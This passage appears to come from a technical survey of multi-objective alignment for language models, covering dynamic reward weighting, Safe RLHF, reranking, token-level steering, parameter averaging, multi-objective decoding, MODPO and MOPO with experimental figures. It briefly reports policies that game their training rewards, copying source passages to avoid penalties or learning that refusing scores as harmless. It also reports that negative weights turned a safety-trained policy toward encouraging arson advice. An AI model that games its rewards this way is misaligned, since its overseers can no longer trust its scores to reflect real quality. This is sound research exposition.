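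After each training step, the algorithm evaluates the policy on validation data and multiplies the next batch's rewards by

$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \text{HV})$$

where $\Delta \text{HV}$ is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 when there is no progress, about 0.63 for the gain of 0.09, and approaches 2 for very large gains. The developer's weights stay as they were. The method makes updates stronger after progress and weaker otherwise, so it adjusts how fast the policy learns more than how the objectives balance.

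The team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear step-by-step reasoning. They tried three sets of weights with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms: GRPO and two simpler relatives, REINFORCE and RLOO. The results are averages over the versions of each policy on its Pareto front, and they are mixed:

- In four of the nine settings, all three averages improved. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, for example, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent, average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity rose from 96.2 to 97.0 per cent.
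- In two settings, both with equal weights, accuracy fell. With REINFORCE it went from 79.8 to 78.8 per cent.
- In the other three, accuracy rose but responses became longer. With RLOO and weights that favoured efficiency, they grew from 565 to 700 tokens, although the weights were meant to keep them short.

The GRPO results are also hard to attribute to the method. The method multiplies every reward in a batch by the same factor, but standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the factor cancels and the advantages stay the same. For REINFORCE, Lu and colleagues suggest that equal weights did badly because the factor was larger with those weights and made the updates too aggressive.

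The second method changes the weights themselves. At each step it calculates a gradient for every objective, $\nabla J_i$, which is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to improve that objective. It then updates each weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu} I_i\Big), \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the size of the change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests that there is still much to learn, and if it points the same way as the others, so that learning it helps them too.

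In the experiment on Qwen3-8B, the weight on brevity quickly fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Under REINFORCE, the method did better than all three sets of fixed weights on every average. Under GRPO, it matched the best accuracy with shorter, clearer responses. Under RLOO, its responses were also shorter and clearer, but less accurate than those from one of the fixed settings. The method also reached its Pareto fronts earlier on average, at around step 63 instead of around step 70.

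These comparisons depend heavily on the training setup. The gradient-based method requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, and the team removed the KL penalty from the rewards and effectively switched off clipping. They trained the fixed-weight policies for this comparison in the same way. The next table compares these fixed-weight policies with the equal-weight policies from the hypervolume experiment. Each cell gives accuracy, average tokens and clarity.

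| Algorithm | Equal weights, hypervolume setup | Equal weights, gradient setup | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2% / 687 / 93.5% | 83.0% / 861 / 96.0% | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | 79.8% / 872 / 99.4% | 76.0% / 1,336 / 85.0% | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% |
| RLOO | 82.0% / 720 / 94.0% | 82.0% / 847 / 93.7% | 82.0% / 701 / 98.0% |

With REINFORCE, equal weights in the hypervolume setup produced much shorter and clearer responses than the gradient-based method did, with nearly the same accuracy. The gradient-based weights clearly help under the conditions they need, but meeting those conditions can worsen results more than the weights improve them.

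The team found better trade-offs on other mathematics problems, on a database-programming task and with three other models. Two further models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained little. Their accuracy consistently fell when their responses became shorter, and no choice of weights could prevent this.

The preference for objectives that agree could be a problem for safety. Suppose the gradient in some direction is 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. Their sum is 1, so $I$ is 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$ and equal starting weights, a single update reduces safety's weight from 0.50 to 0.43. Safety loses weight because it conflicts with a stronger objective, which is often when a developer would want to protect it.

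### Weighting by how much is left to learn

Calculating a gradient for every objective also takes a lot of computation. *SAW* (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting; He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the coefficient of variation, which takes less computation, to indicate how far the policy has learned each objective. This coefficient is the standard deviation of a reward within a batch divided by its mean. It is large when few responses receive the full reward and small when nearly all do, at which point the remaining differences carry little information. SAW makes each weight proportional to its objective's coefficient.

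For example, if 90 per cent of responses are brief enough and 20 per cent are correct, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, and the coefficients of variation are 0.33 and 2. Brevity gets a weight of 0.14 and correctness 0.86. If the share of correct responses rises to 80 per cent and brevity is unchanged, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60. SAW calculates the weights from the current batch alone, so brevity's weight rises again if the policy starts to produce fewer brief responses.

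SAW also counteracts the way standardising can magnify trivial differences. Under GDPO, a deviation of 0.05 on a nearly perfect score can become an advantage of 1.41. Applying SAW after GDPO's standardisation reduces that score's influence.

SAW improved tool calling only slightly. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 32.55 to 33.53 per cent with GRPO and from 33.82 to 34.02 per cent with GDPO. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 36.27 to 36.35 per cent with GRPO and from 35.58 to 36.62 per cent with GDPO. Without SAW, GDPO did worse than GRPO on the larger model, unlike in NVIDIA's experiment with an earlier version of the same benchmark. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations, which reduces noise in testing but not the variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

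SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness on summaries of Reddit posts, on a scale from 0 to 20, from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the test cannot detect whether a policy has overfit to that model's scoring.

SAW's stronger advantage is speed. It added less than 3 per cent to the time for each training step, while gradient-based weights added 159 to 189 per cent. SAW's accuracy was about as good. The experiments used only two rewards at a time.

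The tool-calling runs also show why fixed guesses about difficulty are risky. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward was only beginning to rise, although one might expect the format to be easier to learn than correct calls.

### Choosing the algorithm's aim

Given the same policy, these algorithms can move the balance in opposite directions. Suppose 99 per cent of a policy's answers are safe and half are helpful, but its average cost still exceeds the developer's strict limit. Safe RLHF would raise the weight on safety. SAW would give safety a weight of only 0.09, because 99 per cent of answers already earn the safety reward. The gradient-based method would also lower safety's weight if the safety and helpfulness gradients opposed each other and safety's were smaller.

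All three would be working as designed. The multiplier is meant to enforce a limit on harm, SAW to direct training to objectives whose scores still vary, and the gradient-based method to find the fastest overall improvement. Only Safe RLHF accounts for how serious the remaining 1 per cent of answers are, through its cost model. A developer who wants SAW to reflect priorities can multiply its weights by fixed ones, as He and colleagues suggest. Restoring an equal balance in this example would require a fixed weight on safety about ten times the one on helpfulness, and the right ratio would change as the policy learned.

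Unlike an algorithm that pursues a fixed aim, a person adjusting the balance by hand can look at the responses, decide that the stated aim was wrong and choose another. The third claim of the flexibility argument depends on a person doing this, but the experiments test algorithms with fixed aims, and none compares a person's changes during a run with a good fixed weight. Safe RLHF comes closest, because it tightened the limit between rounds, but it did not test that decision separately.

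Much of the evidence also comes from rewards that a program can compute without a learned reward model. The results for GDPO, for Lu and colleagues' methods and for SAW's tool calling all rely on checks such as counting tokens, verifying a format or comparing an answer with the solution. These results support scoring objectives separately during reinforcement learning, but they are weaker evidence for doing so with scores learned from human preferences, which are noisier and have no natural scale. Training with a limit on harm does not require reinforcement learning either, since SafeDPO, a direct method, trains on the same kind of constrained problem.

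Training builds the chosen aim into the policy, so a developer who later wants a different limit has to train again or apply the limit in some other way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does the latter by leaving the language model unchanged and weighing reward against cost as the model generates each response.

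## How the balance is changed after training

Raising the safety weight in an explicit reward model does not change a policy already trained with the old weights. Without another round of training, developers can use the new weights to select among finished responses or steer the choice of each token, or they can put the weights in the prompt. They can also use the weights to combine several policies, each trained for one objective. This last approach does not need an explicit reward model.

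### Reranking finished responses

The simplest method is to sample $n$ responses to a prompt, score each one on every objective, and return the one with the highest combined score. The weights are used only in the last step, so a developer can try many weights on the same scored samples. The developer can also combine the scores with any rule, including a product or a threshold.

The main drawback is that the language model generates $n$ responses for every one it returns. Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that the selected response scored highly because of an error in the reward model.

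Reranking can only choose from the responses the policy produces. If a suitable response has probability $p$, a set of $n$ samples contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In the keyless-entry example, with equal probabilities under the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained only for helpfulness gives the full answer a probability of 0.952, the partial answer 0.047 and the refusal 0.0003. A developer would need 62 samples for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one partial answer, and about 9,400 for a refusal. Reranking therefore works better on samples from a model that has not already been trained to favour one objective.

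*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows this limit in practice. Its experiments rerank 20 responses from a frozen model by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is a multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF. The team sets $\lambda$ once, using 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled responses each. For each candidate value, they weight the samples by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and calculate the average cost. This average never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the value that just meets the cost limit. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B.

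| Limit on average cost | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Average cost after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | |

Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises the multiplier tenfold, and helpfulness then hardly affects the choice. This model cannot meet a limit of −5.

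The team compared the version that had a limit of −4 with fine-tuned policies on 1,024 prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, it was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF offered a better trade-off than either. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing $\lambda$ made little difference. The team attributes this to GPT-4o-mini not separating helpfulness from harmlessness well, as its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the reward and cost models learned from data closely related to the data behind the reranking scores, so they might register a change in $\lambda$ that users would not notice.

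### Steering each token

A reward model can also guide the language model during generation. Applying the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ from the derivation of DPO one token at a time requires a reward for an unfinished response, but an ordinary reward model is trained only on complete ones. ARGS uses an ordinary reward model on unfinished responses anyway, which makes the scores inaccurate. Transfer-Q generates a continuation for each candidate token and scores the completed response, which is slow.

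Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid both problems by giving the reward model the form of a language model. It assigns a probability $\pi_r$ to each possible next token, and a response's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on ordinary preference pairs. With one such model for each objective, the probability of the next token $y_t$ is proportional to

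$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\,w_i/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen language model and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Changing the balance means changing the exponents.

Suppose the next token is either "Sure" or "Sorry". The frozen model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the helpfulness model 0.8 and 0.2, and the safety model 0.1 and 0.9. With $\beta = 1$ and equal weights, the combined probability of "Sure" is 0.50. It rises to 0.75 when the weight on helpfulness is 0.8 and falls to 0.25 when that weight is 0.2.

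Xu and colleagues prove that every Bradley-Terry reward can be written in this form, up to a shift for each prompt. GenARM's loss is nearly the same as DPO's, but it uses the model's log-probabilities where DPO uses log-ratios to a reference model. GenARM's model counts as a reward model mostly because it is used to steer another model instead of writing the response itself.

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on a single objective, with GPT-4 judging responses to 300 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, GenARM won 51 per cent of comparisons with DPO and 69 per cent with ARGS. It generated 128 tokens in 7.28 seconds, while Transfer-Q took 130.53 seconds. Using a reward model with 7 billion parameters to guide a language model with 70 billion closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the larger model's fine-tuned and DPO versions. With separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness,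 GenARM balanced the two objectives about as well as reinforcement learning repeated for each set of weights.

The experiments on Lagrangian reward augmentation had less success with token-level steering. They tested three decoders, not including GenARM, and all three made responses less helpful than the unsteered model's, according to the reward model. Two of them, ARGS and PARGS, used poorly suited scores. PARGS assumes that every opening of a preferred response is better than the matching opening of the rejected one. The strongest decoder learned to predict the final reward from unfinished text, so the quality of the token-level scores seems to matter more than the decision to steer by token.

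GenARM has to run one reward model per objective, and each is trained separately. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single reward model that takes the objectives' weights as an input. Each training step draws random weights, calculates the loss on each objective's labels, and updates the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses. The weights determine the entries of small matrices inside the model. *UniARM* (2026), which continues this line of work, describes GenARM as combining several models and PARM as combining sets of parameters within one model.

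In a test with three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), a 1.1-billion-parameter PARM model guided a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its trade-offs had a hypervolume of 82.1, against 44.4 for GenARM. PARM took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48.4, so PARM was 1.24 times as fast. Lin and colleagues' description of the method implies a threefold speedup for three objectives. The measured gain was smaller presumably because the large language model accounts for most of the time. PARM is also less flexible, because adding a fourth objective means retraining its shared model on all the trade-offs, whereas GenARM needs only one more reward model.

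In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to adding the rewards together because the sum may hide conflicts between objectives. Their method, CAGE, sets up a game in which each objective has a player who offers the language model payments for choosing certain tokens. A payment can range from zero to the objective's weighted reward. Players gain when the model favours tokens they value, and lose what they pay. For each token, an algorithm searches for payments that no player would want to change alone.

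The game still combines the objectives by linear weighting, but it changes how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove that the game's outcome maximises the weighted sum of the rewards minus two penalties. One is the KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives. The other depends on the candidate token whose probability has fallen most in proportion to its original value.

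In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261, compared with 111 for GenARM and 103 for PARM. But CAGE's initial rewards came from the same two reward models that produced the final scores, which gives it an advantage over methods that learned their rewards from preference labels. PARM also scored below GenARM in this test, whereas Lin and colleagues found the opposite order on a similar task. With three objectives, Chen and colleagues report a much smaller gain over GenARM, from 7.17 to 7.26. The evidence for ranking these methods is therefore weaker than the evidence that steering works.

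### Putting the weights in the prompt

A policy can also learn to follow a balance given in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context uses target scores for this, and Directional Preference Alignment uses weights. With target scores, a training prompt might contain the keyless-entry question and the scores "helpfulness 0.6, safety 0.9", and the partial answer would be the response. After enough examples, changing the scores in the prompt should change the kind of answer the policy gives.

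This method takes the least compute to use, because a single language model writes a single response. The reward models score the training responses beforehand. The policy then has to follow combinations of scores or weights that were rare or absent in training, and *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing guarantees it will. For example, a user could request 1.0 on both scores, but none of the three answers to the keyless-entry question has those scores. Weights avoid this problem because any set of weights has a best attainable answer, although the policy may still fail to find it.

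### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups (Ramé et al.) trains one policy for each objective and then averages their parameters. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the helpfulness and safety policies, the merged policy has parameters $w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$. Changing the balance requires only averaging again with different weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The merged policy takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. The separate policies must have the same architecture and start from the same model.

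Averaging two models' parameters does not in general average their behaviour. A network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ does the same thing with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = b = -1$, but averaging the two settings gives $a = b = 0$, which always returns zero. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in the attention layers of language models, and prove that for policies trained with a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted reward may not lie anywhere between the separately trained ones. Policies that start from the same model usually stay close enough for averaging to work, but an averaging weight of 0.5 is not guaranteed to produce the best policy for equally weighted rewards.

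The results of merging models vary with how the models were trained. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared Safe RLHF with a Rewarded Soup of two policies trained by PPO. According to reward and cost models, the soup was more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but worse on both for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's own method, which merges DPO-trained models, was more helpful but less harmless than the soup for all three.

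### Multiplying the policies' probabilities

Multi-objective decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, also starts with one policy per objective but combines their probabilities instead of their parameters. It has an exact justification for whole responses. Suppose each policy is optimal for its own reward $r_i$, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$:

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

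Now raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Since the weights sum to one, the reference model's probability appears exactly once:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \frac{1}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

The fraction in front depends only on the prompt, and the rest of the right-hand side is the formula for the best policy under the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$. So the weighted geometric mean of the policies, rescaled to sum to one, is the policy that reinforcement learning on the weighted reward would ideally find.

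The keyless-entry question can be used as a check. The first two rows give the best policies for helpfulness alone and for safety alone, again with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Full | Partial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| Safety only | 0.0002 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Choosing one of the two policies at random | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

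For the partial answer, the square root of $0.047 \times 0.269$ is about 0.113, and the same calculation gives about 0.015 for each of the others. Dividing each value by their sum gives the third row, which matches the earlier probabilities from the weighted reward. The partial answer has the highest geometric mean because neither policy makes it very unlikely. Choosing one of the two policies at random would mostly produce the extreme answers.

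This derivation doesn't require an explicit reward model. A developer can train one policy with DPO on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels, then change the balance by changing the exponents. The flexibility argument's claim that a developer can reweight objectives without new labels therefore also holds for direct methods, provided each objective is labeled separately. But multiplying probabilities reproduces only linear weighting, so a developer who wants to switch to a threshold or a product of the scores needs the scores themselves.

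A shared $\beta$ matters because the method only has access to each reward divided by its $\beta$. If the helpfulness policy used 0.1 and the safety policy used 0.2, equal exponents would give helpfulness two thirds of the weight. The developer can correct for this if both values are known. A policy that fell short of its optimum in training is harder to correct for. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss by $2e^{C}L$, where $C$ limits how far the policies are from the reference model in KL divergence and $L$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any response. Errors add up over a response, so an error of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens makes $L$ equal to 2. With $C = 1$, the bound is then about 11, which would be too loose to be informative.

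The derivation is also exact only for whole responses. In practice, the method multiplies the policies' probabilities for each next token, which can give a different result. Suppose two policies each begin with A or B with equal probability. After B, both always continue in the same way. After A, one policy writes X 90 per cent of the time and Y otherwise, while the other does the reverse. A response sampled from the geometric mean over whole responses begins with A 37.5 per cent of the time, because the policies differ in how they continue from A. A response sampled token by token begins with A half the time, because that difference has no effect on the first token. GenARM's token-level rule has the same weakness.

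Despite the approximation, multi-objective decoding did well in experiments with 7-billion-parameter models:

- With PPO-trained policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of objectives. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher. It did worse than retraining when the objectives were harmlessness and humour.
- With DPO-trained policies for helpfulness and safety, it generally beat Rewarded Soups and came slightly behind a direct method that retrains for each set of weights.
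- Lin and colleagues, who also used DPO-trained policies, measured a hypervolume of 90.0 for multi-objective decoding and 69.8 for Rewarded Soups. GenARM reached 99.3 and PARM 113.4.

Small DPO policies can also steer a larger model. Lin and colleagues used two DPO policies with 7 billion parameters each to guide a frozen model with 65 billion. GenARM's explicit reward models did better in this experiment, with a hypervolume of 114.8 compared with 96.6 for the DPO policies.

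The method can even combine models trained for unrelated purposes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. The combination's score does not always fall between those of its parts. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with two general models. With 75 per cent of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone, and also did better on reasoning. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0 on the coding test, lower than any of the three models alone.

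Weights can also be negative. When Shi and colleagues gave the helpfulness policy a weight of 5 and the safety policy a weight of −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined policy gave encouraging advice on arson. A policy trained to be safe can therefore be used to produce unsafe responses, so a provider that lets users set the weights would need to restrict their range.

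The methods divide their costs differently between training and use. In the table, $k$ is the number of objectives.

| Method | Trained in advance | Run for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | $k$ reward models | Language model and $k$ reward models, $n$ times each |
| GenARM | $k$ reward models | Language model and $k$ reward models |
| PARM | 1 reward model | Language model and 1 reward model |
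| Weights or scores in the prompt | Reward models and 1 language model | 1 language model |
| Rewarded Soups | $k$ language models | 1 merged language model |
| Multi-objective decoding | $k$ language models | $k$ language models |

Training the language models for the last two methods with PPO also requires $k$ reward models, while DPO requires none. Reranking and GenARM can work without training the language model itself, which saves the most compute when that model is very large. Rewarded Soups takes more compute in advance but adds none to each response, so it suits a service that answers many requests with the same few settings.

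### Fitting the weights to one user

Few users could say whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on helpfulness, but they can choose between two responses. If the scores are already fixed, those choices can reveal the weights. For two responses whose scores on objective $i$ differ by $\Delta_i$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the user prefers the first as

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

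This is logistic regression with one unknown per objective, so it needs far less data than training a reward model. An overall label is enough here because each objective's score is also available, as in the experiment where Cao and colleagues recovered the priorities of language-model judges.

The number of comparisons a user must make depends on how much the responses in each pair differ. Suppose the weights on helpfulness and safety are $w$ and $1-w$, and in each pair one response leads by $d$ on helpfulness and trails by $d$ on safety. If $w$ is near 0.5, the standard error of the estimate of $w$ after $m$ comparisons is about $1/(d\sqrt{m})$. With $d = 1$, a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 comparisons. With $d = 2$, it takes 25, and a standard error of 0.05 takes 100.

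A standard error of 0.1 is often enough. An estimate of 0.5 would then have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 0.7, and for the keyless-entry question every weight in that range selects the partial answer.

Larger differences between the responses help only up to a point. If the user's weight is 0.8, the same precision takes about 35 comparisons with $d = 2$, 21 with $d = 4$ and 48 with $d = 8$. With $d = 8$, the user chooses the more helpful response almost every time, so each choice reveals little about the weight. It is better to pick each new pair so that the current estimate predicts a close decision. With a perfectly consistent user, each such choice would halve the range of possible weights, and five would narrow it to about 0.03. Real users are less consistent, so five comparisons give a rough setting at most.

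Estimating a person's weights takes more comparisons when there are more objectives, especially if their scores rise and fall together. A few dozen choices could not determine separate weights for all 19 of ArmoRM's scores, because many sets of weights would explain those choices equally well. A developer can start from the average user's weights and adjust them gradually as each person makes choices, or offer only two or three adjustable objectives.

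Any of the methods above can use the fitted weights. The scores can come from an explicit reward model, or they could be the log-ratios of separately trained DPO policies to their reference model, although scoring a response would then require running every policy on it. Either way, the fit only works for users whose preferences are linear, which excludes those who insist on a minimum level of safety.

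## How direct preference methods handle several objectives

A direct method can also train a policy for weights the developer has already chosen. The simplest approaches use ordinary DPO and change only the labels, the loss or the finished models. More complex ones make balancing the objectives part of training. Like RLHF, they all need separate labels or scores for each objective.

### Relabelling, loss weighting and merging

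Relabelling keeps the pairs of responses and replaces the labels. The developer calculates a weighted total of each response's scores on the objectives, marks the response with the higher total as preferred, and runs DPO again. This requires scores because comparisons do not show how much better one response is than the other. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, a comparison on each objective does not determine which should be preferred when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6.

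The developer can also combine the scores by another rule, such as a product or a threshold, because DPO needs only the resulting label.

If the developer always labels the response with the higher combined reward as preferred, a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3. To preserve information about the size of the lead, the developer can draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so that a response with a lead of 1 is preferred 73 per cent of the time. Given enough labels, DPO then has the same target policy as RLHF with the combined reward.

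*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a toy problem where each prompt $x$ and response $y$ is a number between 0 and 1. It reports that DPO on the relabelled pairs missed large parts of the Pareto front, while maximising the first reward subject to a minimum on the second came close to it.

The test is weaker evidence against relabelling than it seems, because one set of weights can produce only one point on a front. In one of the two settings, both rewards are concave in $y$, so varying the weights could reach the whole front. In the other, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, and every linear weighting favours an extreme response, 0 or 1. But for $x = 0$, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives average rewards of 0.50 and −0.35, while the response 0.5 gives 0.25 and −0.41. The random policy is better on both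 average rewards, so this setting raises the earlier disagreement about single responses and averages again.

Loss weighting needs only comparisons. It calculates the DPO loss on each objective's labels and minimises the weighted sum:

$$w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(1)} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(2)}$$

Weighting the losses can rank responses differently from weighting the rewards. Suppose a detailed answer scores 2 higher than a cautious one on helpfulness and 4 lower on safety, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious answer has the higher weighted reward, since $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$. But the detailed answer wins 88 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 2 per cent of safety comparisons. The weighted average is 54 per cent, so DPO with weighted losses ranks the detailed answer higher. Once a response wins nearly always, a larger lead barely raises its win rate,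 which is also why pooled labels behave like a Borda count.

Merging applies the Rewarded Soups method to single-objective DPO policies. It takes the least compute of the three when a developer wants many weightings of the objectives, since a new weighting needs no further training.

### MODPO: the other objectives as a margin

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), the extension of DPO that Zhou and colleagues propose, targets the weighted reward itself. It uses preference pairs for one objective, $k$, and scores for all the others. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for a reward determines that reward up to a shift for each prompt. With the weighted reward in place of the single one,

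$$w_k r_k(x,y) + \sum_{i \ne k} w_i r_i(x,y) = s(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $s(x,y)$ is again $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Solving for $r_k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(s(x,y) - \sum_{i \ne k} w_i r_i(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)\Big)$$

The labels for objective $k$ depend on differences in $r_k$, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

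$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_k}\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$$m = \sum_{i \ne k} w_i \big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the preferred response's weighted score on the other objectives minus the rejected response's. With a single objective, $w_k = 1$ and $m = 0$, so the loss reduces to the DPO loss.

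In the earlier pair of answers about medication, the detailed one leads by 4 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on safety. With DPO on helpfulness labels, the target gap in implicit reward would be 4. With MODPO and equal weights, the margin is $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$ and the target gap is 1, since $(1 - (-1))/0.5 = 4$. The target gap equals the difference in weighted reward. If the detailed answer trailed by 6 on safety, the target would be −1, and the policy would learn to favour the cautious answer even though every training label concerned helpfulness.

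MODPO therefore avoids reinforcement learning but still needs a scorer for every objective except $k$. For long-form answers, Zhou and colleagues took the margin from the explicit relevance, factuality and completeness models of Wu and colleagues. For safety, they took it from the implicit reward of a policy they had trained with DPO on harmlessness labels. An explicit reward model for harmlessness worked about as well.

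Each new set of weights requires training the policy again, because the weights are part of its loss, but the scorers can be reused. The loss is also undefined at $w_k = 0$, where the team used the harmlessness policy instead.

The safety experiments trained Alpaca, a model derived from LLaMA-7B, on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. Training with six weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1, produced a front for each method. In a controlled version, the BeaverTails reward and cost models relabelled the pairs and scored the results. MODPO's fronts were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF for both values of $\beta$. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model trained with reinforcement learning easily learns that refusing is harmless. With $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's advantage was clearer, but its policy had moved somewhat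 further from the reference model.

MODPO also consistently beat loss weighting and merged DPO models in this test. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of its lead over loss weighting to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of labels at once. The distortion in the detailed-answer example may be another reason.

With the original human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, since the test prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better front. For long-form answers, the team trained LLaMA-7B to balance overall preference against relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO beat RLHF in all three cases, as scored by the reward models used in training. When overall preference had a low weight, some policies learned to copy the source passages to avoid errors or omissions.

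MODPO was also much cheaper:

| Task | MODPO, GPU-hours per policy | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form answers | 9.4 | 34.0 |

At these rates, training policies for five sets of safety weights would take 20 GPU-hours instead of 69. The comparison dates from 2023 and covers models with 7 billion parameters, so the saving may differ for GRPO or for current systems. No people judged the responses, and the tasks did not include multi-turn conversation or mathematics.

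### Limits without a reward model

Agnihotri and colleagues replace weights with limits. Their method, Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), works with the probability that a response beats a response from the policy that generated the dataset. One objective is primary, and each of the others has a lower bound. With $p$ as the winning probability on the primary objective, $q_k$ as the winning probability on objective $k$, and $b_k$ as its bound, MOPO solves

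$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[p] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[q_k] \ge b_k$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A bound of 0.6 on safety means that the trained policy's responses must beat the dataset's on safety at least 60 per cent of the time. The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to

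$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big(p(y) + \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)\big)\Big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises when the policy falls short of its bound, much like the multiplier in Safe RLHF. The keyless-entry example illustrates this if its scores are treated as winning probabilities, with helpfulness as the primary objective, equal reference probabilities and $\tau = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy gives the full answer 81 per cent of the time, and its average safety score is 0.34. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives the partial answer 53 per cent of the time and the full answer 41 per cent, and its average safety score rises to 0.62, which satisfies a bound of 0.6.

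MOPO trains only on responses already in the dataset, raising their log-probability in proportion to the factor above. Because a finite dataset can overstate how often a response wins, the algorithm applies the bounds to a pessimistic estimate of $q_k$.

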